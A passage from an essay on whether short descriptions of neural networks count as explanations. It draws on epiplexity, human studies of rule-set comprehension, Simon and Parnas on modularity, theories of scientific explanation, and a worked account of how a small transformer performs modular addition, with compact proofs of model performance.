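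A reader with little time may therefore need a longer description. Before pocket calculators, engineers used printed tables of logarithms even though a short formula generates every entry. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep too, given how long training takes. So someone who wants to know how it plays needs a description that takes less work to use, even if it is longer than the training code.

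Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, is an extreme case. Its first 1,000 bits are enough to determine whether each program of up to 1,000 bits stops. A table with a yes or no for each string of up to that length would have about 2¹⁰⁰¹ entries. But to use omega, someone would have to run all possible programs side by side until the total probability of those that had stopped matched the known bits, which would take unimaginably long. Bennett notes that omega's digits are random, so a person who looked at them would see no pattern.

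### What a reader with limited time can find

Even a short description that runs quickly is no help to a reader who can't find it. Finzi and colleagues take account of this by adding a time limit to the minimum description length principle. They consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data, and generate examples, within T steps. For data X, they choose the program P* that minimises

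|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data that might occur. They then give each part of the minimum its own name:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

S_T is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures how much structure an observer with T steps can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that this observer can't predict. For a million coin tosses, the entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero, because a very short program can assign equal probability to both outcomes. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both quantities are small.

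A pseudorandom string shows why the time limit matters. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. One method, which Finzi and colleagues describe, uses the seed as an encryption key and encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. Someone who knows the method and the key can decrypt the string and recover the sequence of numbers. Someone without the key would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so they can do little better than write down all million bits.

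Finzi and colleagues prove this for any secure generator that stretches k bits into n. For observers limited to fast programs,

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test might have over guessing. The string therefore has almost as much time-bounded entropy as n coin tosses, and almost no structure that the observer can learn. But its shortest description is at most about k bits plus the code of the generator. The generator is also fast, so the string isn't logically deep. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if it is hard to work out a nearly shortest program for it from the object itself.

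The frozen starting weights in the random-subspace experiments also come from a short seed, but a reader who saw only the weights would take them for random numbers. Failing to find a pattern in a network's weights therefore doesn't prove that they have no short description.

A time limit can also make a longer description more useful. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the grid, but a limited observer does better to learn which objects appear and how they behave. A glider, for example, is a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps. Someone who knows this can predict its position with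 one division instead of updating the grid 4,000 times. The facts about gliders follow from the rules, so they add nothing to the shortest description of the game, but they let a person predict what will happen.

Epiplexity still measures how much structure a limited observer can extract, not whether a person can read it. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks on the data, and the structure these networks extract ends up in their weights. Limiting the running time also doesn't favour readable programs over unreadable ones that are equally fast. A time limit would rule out using omega, but not the four-instruction sign program, which is short and fast.

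## Do people understand shorter models better?

A program can be short and quick to run and still be hard to read. Researchers have studied how much length matters to readers by giving people models or explanations of different sizes and testing what they could do with them. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online to use small sets of rules about imaginary aliens. In one set, an alien is sad if it rains at the weekend, and a sad alien likes vegetables and candy, or spices. Participants saw the alien's situation, the rules and a recommended meal, and decided whether the meal agreed with the rules. Because the aliens were imaginary, nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Other participants did the same task with symptoms and medicines.

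Largely the same team recruited another 900 people for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) and added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a suitable meal or medicine themselves. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether a change in the alien's situation would change the answer.

Both studies separately varied the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition recurred. A new concept stands for a combination of conditions, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. The table gives the average number of seconds that each change added to the time taken to answer correctly.

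| Change | Narayanan: recipes | Narayanan: medicines | Lage: recipes | Lage: medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

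Lage and colleagues estimate that new concepts added about 20 seconds and extra length about 10. These totals depend on the ranges they tested, which were one to five concepts and two to ten lines. In the earlier study, eight more lines added 26 to 30 seconds and four more concepts added 18 to 34, so length mattered about as much. The design may also have made concepts appear to add more time than lines. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so each extra one added a step of reasoning. They could skip lines that didn't apply, so an extra line mostly added text to search.

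Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any of these changes on accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules mainly slowed people down. The researchers expect a time limit would have turned the delays into errors. They also kept only the 367 people who had done well enough on practice questions. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. But the counterfactual questions changed the alien's situation, not the rules, so the results don't show whether a reader can predict the effect of changing part of a model.

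### Why naming a concept slowed people down

Participants took 8 to 15 seconds longer when the rules defined their concepts separately. Both teams had expected named concepts to save time, because they can make the rules shorter. For example, if "checking the news or coughing" occurs in two rules, writing it out twice takes ten words, whereas defining it once as "windy" and using that name twice takes eight.

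Each definition adds a line, but Narayanan and colleagues judged the delay too large to be explained by the extra lines alone. A reader also has to find the definition, remember its result and find the rule that uses it, instead of working through one long line. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan and that highlighting the relevant words might help, though they didn't test this.

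The experiments also gave people no chance to become familiar with the names, because every question involved a different alien and each definition was useful for only one question. Both teams cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which keeps information available while someone is using it. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are three items, or cognitive chunks, for someone who recognises the names of three American agencies, but nine for anyone else. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made a program quicker to simulate. A name therefore saves effort only once the reader has learned it, and a count of words or bits does not include the effort of learning it.

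### Preferring a rule and understanding it

Programs that learn rules from data usually favour short ones, and researchers have often assumed that these are also easier to understand. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, quote Pazzani's objection from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. In a 2013 review, Freitas also pointed out several drawbacks of using size as the only measure. Researchers still use size, though sometimes more carefully. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count the nonzero weights in linear models and the nodes in decision trees, but use these counts only to compare models of the same type.

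Fürnkranz and colleagues review studies with conflicting results. In 2011 Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. In the same year Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of two subjects. The students found larger models more comprehensible for employment contracts, which they were expected to know something about, and less comprehensible for contact lenses. In an older study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display that gave a weight for every attribute.

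Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 390 people, who made about 3,000 judgments. In the first, participants saw pairs of rules that were about equally accurate and chose the more plausible one. For example, one rule might classify a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the other used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The team found no preference for shorter rules across four topics. People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match) and about the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for rules about films and traffic accidents.

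Part of this preference came from misreading the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't all have to be both, so a longer list can seem to cover more cases. But each condition added to a rule narrows the cases it covers. The team repeated the experiment with extra screening questions to test whether people read "and" logically. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The new questions also excluded many more people (44% failed the mushroom quiz, up from 13%), so the participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

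A plausible rule isn't necessarily one that people can use. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" identifies elephants, but a longer rule that also mentions their size, skin, ears and tusks gives a better idea of what they are like. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore define comprehensibility separately from plausibility, as how accurately people apply a model to new cases, and their experiments don't measure it. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025), 117 people rated explanations written by distilled language models on five aspects of quality. Those ratings also don't show whether people could have predicted the models' answers.

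### A theory that helped with two moves and harmed with three

An explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised form of noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Before and after training, each participant chose moves on 15 boards, five each for wins in one, two and three moves. During training, everyone saw examples of right and wrong moves, and half also received explanations based on a theory that a computer program had learned by playing.

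The theory relies on pairs, where a player holds two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs at once, because the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with no pairs. To win in three moves, the player should make exactly one pair, which the opponent is forced to block, and still be able to win in two moves after the block.

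Ai and colleagues analysed results from 58 online participants whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low. On boards with a two-move win, participants who had received explanations did better after training than those who had learned from examples alone. On boards with a three-move win, scores fell after participants received explanations. There was no clear difference on boards with a one-move win.

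To account for this, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns learning. If learners have to find the right theory among all those of similar size, the number of candidates is

mⁿ p^((1+j)n),

where n is the number of rules in the theory, m the number of patterns a rule can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the greatest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4 and p and j are both 2. Four rules then give about a million candidates. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

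The other limit is that applying the theory has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the sizes of the expressions that a computer would process while running the theory. For a one-move win, the explanation saves no work, because the player still has to look for the move that completes a set. For a two-move win, counting pairs replaces a search through the player's moves, the opponent's replies and the player's next moves. The idea of a pair is one more thing to learn, but it makes each decision shorter. But Ai and colleagues taught it to both groups, so their results don't show how much it helped by itself.

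The evidence for exact limits on how many rules people can manage is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated a limit of two rules for the general public and four for students. They based these estimates on how much of the strategy participants could put into words in the same experiments, so the limits come partly from the results they are meant to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

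### Predicting a model without deciding better

A short, transparent model can be easier to predict without leading to better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw how much each fact contributed to the price, while others saw only the model's predictions. All four versions made the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment near the end.

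Participants who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw the workings of the eight-input model were the worst, even worse than people who saw no workings, although the description they saw was complete and correct.

But the people who saw the short, transparent model did not follow its predictions more closely than those who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped, since it was more accurate on average than the participants. Transparency also made people less likely to correct a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high, and people who could see this calculation stayed closer to the wrong price than those who couldn't.

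The team suspected that people were overlooking the unusual apartment because they had too much else to read. In the fourth experiment, they added a note about what was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. Noticing such a mistake takes attention and some knowledge of apartments as well as an understanding of the model, so making the model shorter won't always help.

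### Memory and mental steps

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, distinguished between reading an explanation and remembering it. They trained one small neural network to classify wines and another to classify mushrooms, each from six measurements. They explained each network with a simpler model that agreed with it on 90% of the cases used. Some of the 340 participants saw a decision tree, some a list of weights to multiply and add, and some a mixture. Each person predicted the network's answer 40 times, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

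The length of the explanation made no significant difference, whether the tree had two levels or three, or the list had three weights or six. One possible reason is that an explanation's total size overstates the work of using it. A third level can double a tree's end points from four to eight, but a reader following one path has only one more question to answer. Someone reading a list of six weights can ignore the smallest.

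People predicted 78.7% of the mushroom answers correctly with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory, where guessing would give 50%. For lists of weights, having the explanation in view made no significant difference. To use a tree from memory, the reader has to remember the right thresholds in the right order, whereas someone who has forgotten the exact weights may still remember which measurements matter most.

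Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a simulated reader, which stores measurements, weights and rules as chunks in a memory that sometimes fails. It chooses the way of reasoning, s, with the highest value of

V(s) = U(s) − γ E[T(s)],

where U(s) is the chance of a correct answer, E[T(s)] the expected time and γ the cost of each second. After they adjusted its settings to each participant, its accuracy closely followed people's across 12 combinations of network, explanation and testing condition (a correlation of 0.91).

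Length therefore stands in for several demands on a reader: how much to search through, how much to remember at once and how many steps to carry out. A short description can still require a lot of memory or many steps. Massalin's four-instruction sign program takes little reading, but the reader has to keep track of two registers and a carry flag while working through every step. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe about directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except onto roads with prime numbers or presidents' names. The directions are short, but the driver has to check the number or name of every road on the left.

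### When the reader is a language model

Some recent studies replace human readers with language models. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to design prediction models whose printed descriptions another language model could understand. The reader, usually GPT-4o, was given only the description and answered questions about what the model would predict, which inputs mattered, and what would happen if an input changed. The team held back 157 of the 200 questions from the design process.

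Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 on the held-back questions, while TabPFN, a much more accurate black-box model, scored 0.17. The best new designs combined high accuracy with scores of 0.7 to 0.8. They often did this by limiting the length of the description in advance, for example by fixing the depth of a tree or the number of inputs shown. Designs whose descriptions grew with the data scored badly. The form of the description also mattered. In one test, GPT-4o had a complete linear equation but failed to work out which input would produce a given output. A decision tree would have made the answer easier to find.

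Some descriptions were easy to read because they left things out. One design printed a single slope for each input but predicted with a more complicated curve. Other designs printed answers to the development questions and scored much lower on unseen questions. Scores were similar with a different language model as the reader (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85), but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the scores reflect what people can understand.

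*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reports that explanations of similar complexity can differ in usefulness. Explanations built from interacting phrases were about as complex as those that scored single words, but in nine of twelve cases they were the best at helping another model reproduce the original model's predictions.

### From ten rules to billions of weights

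People's working memory doesn't grow with the network they are studying, so the limits in these experiments should apply to anything a person has to use at once. Even the concepts behind a single decision by an image classifier can exceed these limits. In a human study for *Clarity* (2026), participants saw up to 70 concepts at a time that a classifier had used, and judged from them whether the classifier was right. The researchers chose this maximum to avoid overwhelming people, but it is ten times Miller's estimate of how many items someone can hold in mind.

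The experiments are weaker evidence about how to explain a whole network. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and those rules described the imagined system completely and correctly. With a large network, researchers first have to find an account and then check that it matches what the network does. They can also spend months learning the account's vocabulary, whereas participants in the alien experiments faced a new set of rules with every question. Defining a concept separately might save time for a researcher who uses it hundreds of times. Lage and colleagues ask whether new concepts become more worthwhile when a model has very many inputs.

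Studies of larger networks have mostly tested people on one part at a time. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), more than 200 people judged the concepts that components of large vision models respond to. Automatic interpretability scores, which often did better than the participants, were also higher for networks when training had pushed more of their activations towards zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so the researchers also worked through circuits for three tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Someone who understands each part may still be unable to predict what the parts will do together, and the alien experiments suggest that combining them takes readers the most time.

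## What must a short description have besides brevity?

Programmers and scientists have long had to describe other large systems, and their work suggests five properties that might turn a short description into an explanation: modularity, locality, abstraction, answers to what-if questions, and a vocabulary the reader already has. A description can have any one of these and still leave the reader unable to predict what the system will do.

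### Modularity

Modularity is division into parts that people can understand and change largely independently. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a similar property, near-decomposability, without referring to understanding. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and cubicles with thin partitions. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ, and after several days the whole building is at one temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature. If there are 20 rooms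 with ten cubicles each, an observer soon needs 20 thermometers instead of 200.

Simon argues that this property makes complex systems understandable. Someone who studies the relations between two nations doesn't have to track every citizen's dealings with every foreigner. We might not be able to understand a complex system without such divisions, because following all its interactions would take more memory and calculation than people can manage.

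Modular structure can also shorten a description. Simon shows a grid of 64 letters made of four small blocks that each occur four times. Naming the blocks, then naming two larger patterns built from them, reduces the description to 35 symbols. Each new name stands for a part that recurs in the grid, so the reader learns how the grid is organised.

To explain why modular systems are common in nature, Simon compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins these into larger groups of ten, and so loses little at each interruption. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, adding n parts in a row without one takes on average

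(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

attempts. For each finished watch, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts and Hora about 1,170. The ratio is roughly 2,000, half of Simon's own rougher estimate of 4,000. Simon concludes that complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. This gives little reason to expect modular neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together and an interruption doesn't undo its progress.

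Near-decomposability also doesn't guarantee understanding. Two image classifiers with no connections between them form a perfectly decomposable system, but each is as hard to understand as it would be alone.

### Locality

Parnas (1972) shows in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that it matters how someone divides a system. His example is a program that lists every rotation of every line of a text in alphabetical order. The rotations of "cats chase mice" are the line itself, "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase".

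Most programmers would write one module for each step: reading the lines, rotating them, alphabetising them and printing the result. Parnas calls this the flowchart approach. His alternative, information hiding, puts one design decision in each module, so that the other modules don't depend on it. For example, only the line-storage module contains the details of how text is arranged in memory. Other modules can retrieve the third letter of the second word of line 40 without relying on those details.

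If a programmer changes how the computer stores the lines, every module of the flowchart version has to change, but only one module of the information-hiding version. The flowchart version is also harder to read. Its printing module uses tables whose layout makes sense only to someone who knows how the reading, rotating and alphabetising modules work. Parnas concludes that this version is "only comprehensible as a whole", although each of its modules is small and has a clear job. He calls his more favourable view of the information-hiding version a subjective judgment.

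The two versions differ mainly in locality. In a local description, each part depends on few others, so a reader can understand one part while knowing little about the rest. Simon's "empty world hypothesis" gives a reason to expect that local descriptions are often possible. It holds that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a description can leave out most pairs. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, but if each part interacts with only five others, the description has to cover just 2,500 interactions. Locality also reduces how much a reader has to hold in mind at once, which was a main source of difficulty in the experiments with people.

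Parnas adds that the two versions might be identical once they are compiled to machine code. He explains that programmers need that form only to run the program, and use other forms to change and understand it. A weight file is also a form for running a program. A network whose weights show no clear divisions might therefore still have a modular description, but someone would have to find it.

The Game of Life shows that locality isn't enough. Each cell depends only on its neighbours, yet a person who knows the rules and the starting grid usually can't tell what the grid will look like much later without simulating it. Similarly, a unit in a heavily pruned network may have only three inputs, but this doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what they represent.

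### Abstraction

Abstraction means covering many cases or implementations with one statement by leaving out detail that makes no difference. Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, builds a theory of scientific explanation on this idea. He argues that a good explanation of an event describes only the causes that make a difference to whether it happens.

One of Strevens's examples is Boyle's law, which states that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. The usual explanation assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do, but the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law, and the false assumption helps readers see this. Explanations in economics and biology often show that a system will reach the same final state from any starting point. They leave out the path because every path ends in the same state, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

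An explanation needs a limit on how much detail it leaves out, because "or" can make any statement more general. A window may break because a rock hit it or because a sonic boom shook it, but "a rock or a sonic boom" explains neither break well. Strevens therefore looks for the best balance of three qualities, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists as generality, cohesion and accuracy. Cohesion requires the cases that a statement covers to have similar underlying physics. Similarly, "it adds up the digits or consults a stored list" is true of two very different networks that recognise multiples of 9, but explains neither.

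The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports Potochnik's objection that biologists use the same equations for the numbers of lions and zebras as for spiders and flies, and find them explanatory even though the animals have little in common physically. Strevens replies that scientists may treat part of a system as a black box, taking for granted that it does its job, as long as someone could later explain how.

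An abstract description can also leave out too much, because which details matter depends on the question. "This program returns the sign of its input" applies to every possible version of the program, and the details it omits make no difference to the output. But we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone deleted the third instruction.

### Answers to what-if questions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, makes such questions the core of explanation. An explanation should show how the outcome would have been different if the conditions had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂:

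Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U stands for unknown influences. The formula is far from a law of nature. But if a₁ is 2 and one more unit of water really would make the plant about two units taller, the formula explains something about the plant's height.

This test excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't become pregnant, but he wouldn't become pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain it. Explanations can also meet the test to different degrees. A spring's pull grows in proportion to its stretch until the spring breaks, so this rule applies only to questions about moderate stretches. The law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of changes, so it applies to more questions.

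A weight file passes this test too easily, since anyone with a computer can change a weight and run the network to see what happens. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that early versions of Woodward's theory have a similar problem in science generally, because they can't show that the explanations of biology or psychology are ever better than detailed physical ones. For a human reader, the theory must also require that the reader can work out the answers without running the system.

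### A vocabulary the reader knows

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms that people understand. They say these terms should come from knowledge of the task. For images, the terms might be colours, materials and objects instead of pixels. For biological sequences, they might be motifs, which are short patterns that biologists recognise.

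Familiar words don't explain much by themselves. Someone could turn a weight file into a million plain sentences such as "the connection from unit 12 to unit 40 has a strength of 0.8". Readers would know every word but understand the network no better. Unfamiliar terms are also easier to fix than most other faults in a description, because people can learn new terms if they expect to use them often enough.

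### Five descriptions compared

The table applies these properties to four descriptions from earlier sections and to a commented program. The program is the ordinary version of the sign function, with a separate line for each case and a note such as "negative numbers give −1".

| Description | Modular | Local | Abstract | Answers what-if questions without running | Familiar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
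| Zip file of weights | No | No, readers must decode earlier parts first | No, it keeps every detail | No | No |
| Pruned network | Not usually | Partly, each unit has fewer inputs | Hardly, it omits weights but states no general pattern | No | No |
| Random-subspace vector | No, each number affects every weight | No | No, it specifies one exact network | No | No |
| Four-instruction sign program | No | No, one instruction relies on another's side effect | Partly, the same steps handle every input | Only if the reader traces every step | Only for machine-code programmers |
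| Commented program | Yes, one line per case | Yes | Yes, the notes omit registers and flags | Yes | Yes |

The commented program has all five properties, although it is longer than the four-instruction version. But a computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so a comment can be false. If a programmer changes a line and forgets to update its comment, the description stays just as clear but is no longer correct. Someone therefore has to check any explanation against the system it describes.

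### A network that adds as a clock does

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that add two numbers and wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each has a middle layer of 512 units. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, the network gave the right answer for all 3,481.

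Earlier researchers had worked out most of the procedure. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and averages the positions of the two numbers it has to add. The average lies halfway between them in angle, and doubling its angle gives the position of the sum. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 9 is at 270°. The halfway angle is 240°, and doubling it gives 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4. The network does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, which sets the angle between consecutive numbers.

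In 2023, Zhong and colleagues ran the middle layer on every possible input and found that it doubles the angle, but this didn't show how it does so. Yip and colleagues instead looked for patterns in the weights leading into and out of each unit. Plotted against the numbers from 0 to 58, these weights form waves. Nearly every unit has one main frequency, which is almost always the same for its inputs and outputs. Each wave also has a phase, which is how far it is shifted. The phase of a unit's output wave is almost exactly twice the phase φ of its input wave, and the phases of different units are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

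Suppose the network is adding a and b, so the halfway angle is s = k(a + b)/2. Apart from a scaling factor, a unit with phase φ has the activation max(0, cos(s + φ)). It multiplies this by cos(kc + 2φ) and adds the result to the score of each possible answer c. Adding up many such units approximates the area under a curve, and calculus gives the exact area:

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

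where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

To derive this, let θ = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels by symmetry, leaving cos(k(a + b − c)) times the area under cos θ cos 2θ between −90° and 90°, which is ⅔.

Each unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area, as when students first learn to approximate an integral. When a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units would give 0.785 and sixteen would give 0.693. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely has over a hundred units at frequency 12 alone.

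One statement therefore covers the whole layer. Listing how each input number affects each unit, and how each unit affects each answer, takes 2 × 59 × 512 = 60,416 numbers. If we ignore the smaller waves, each unit needs only a frequency, a phase and a weight, so the layer takes 1,536 numbers and one formula. This compression was possible only because someone had understood what the units have in common. This description is about twice as long as the 750-number random-subspace description of a digit classifier, but each of its numbers has a meaning.

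A reader can also use the formula to answer what-if questions. Removing one unit leaves a gap one rectangle wide, so the scores should barely change. Removing every unit whose phase lies in one part of the circle should distort the scores much more for some sums than for others.

The formula initially left out an important detail. If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, their average is close to the centre and hardly points in any direction, so the scores for such pairs should be weak. But a formula without this weakness fitted the network's scores better, accounting for 98% of their variation instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to smaller waves in the same units, usually at twice the main frequency, which strengthen the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite. A reader can ignore these waves for most sums but needs them to explain why the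 network succeeds on the difficult ones.

The account also applies to other networks, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, every unit's main input and output frequencies matched, and in 54 of those 100, the phases were roughly even. The layer still approximated the integral to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports doubled phases and, in large networks, evenly spread phases.

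Researchers have looked for a still more general account. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that in several network designs, each first-layer unit is well approximated by a sum of waves, one for each input number. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the solutions earlier researchers took for different algorithms are versions of the same algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified by its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. If they are right, someone who understands one of these networks already knows a good deal about the others.

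### Explanations that shorten proofs

An explanation that covers every unit can replace a large number of tests. Yip and colleagues used theirs to prove a limit on how far the middle layer can depart from the integral, without running the layer on any input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from φ. They added up these possible errors, plus a term for phases that aren't exactly doubled, in one pass through the units. The limit holds for every pair of numbers.

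For the four main frequencies, the proof shows that the error is at most 48 to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual errors are 3 to 5%. The gap is large mainly because Yip and colleagues couldn't efficiently calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The proof also covers only the middle layer, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the network adds correctly.

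Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and its length is measured in the arithmetic operations needed to check it, not bits. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is long. A short proof is useful only if its guarantee is good, because the shortest possible proof requires no operations and guarantees nothing.

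Each of these networks has a single attention head that gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues turned parts of this explanation into shorter proofs. For example, they showed that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough, because the results for these guarantee the results for the rest.

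| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| The network's separate paths for attention, copying and the last number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also the pattern in the attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the quantities that someone still has to measure because the explanation doesn't determine them. Knowing about the separate paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Among certain proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better when the network matched the assumed attention pattern more closely. A proof can therefore show whether an explanation is faithful to the network as well as short.

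This could help researchers choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same task, both seemingly valid. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many explanatory virtues into account at once. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since used compact proofs to compare explanations of networks that perform modular addition and related operations, and more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. However, people have had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper proposes to overcome this obstacle with crosscoders, auxiliary networks related to sparse autoencoders.

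A more fundamental difficulty is that small errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several connected parts of the network separately, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the assumed error far larger than the real one, and they lost the guarantee. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

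### Does an explanation have to be short?

Zhang and colleagues' survey counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though its tens of millions of lines might overwhelm a developer. Nobody can hold all of it in mind, but a programmer who wants to know how Linux handles a keyboard can find the relevant files and read them. If this counts as understanding, a complete explanation doesn't have to be short.

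A complete explanation of a large language model could be accurate, readable in every part and still too long for anyone to finish. Hendrycks and Hiscott objected in 2025 that an account too long for people to grasp may not be adequate. Someone responsible for an AI system may need to know whether it will ever behave dangerously, and reading a few parts of the explanation at a time might not settle that.

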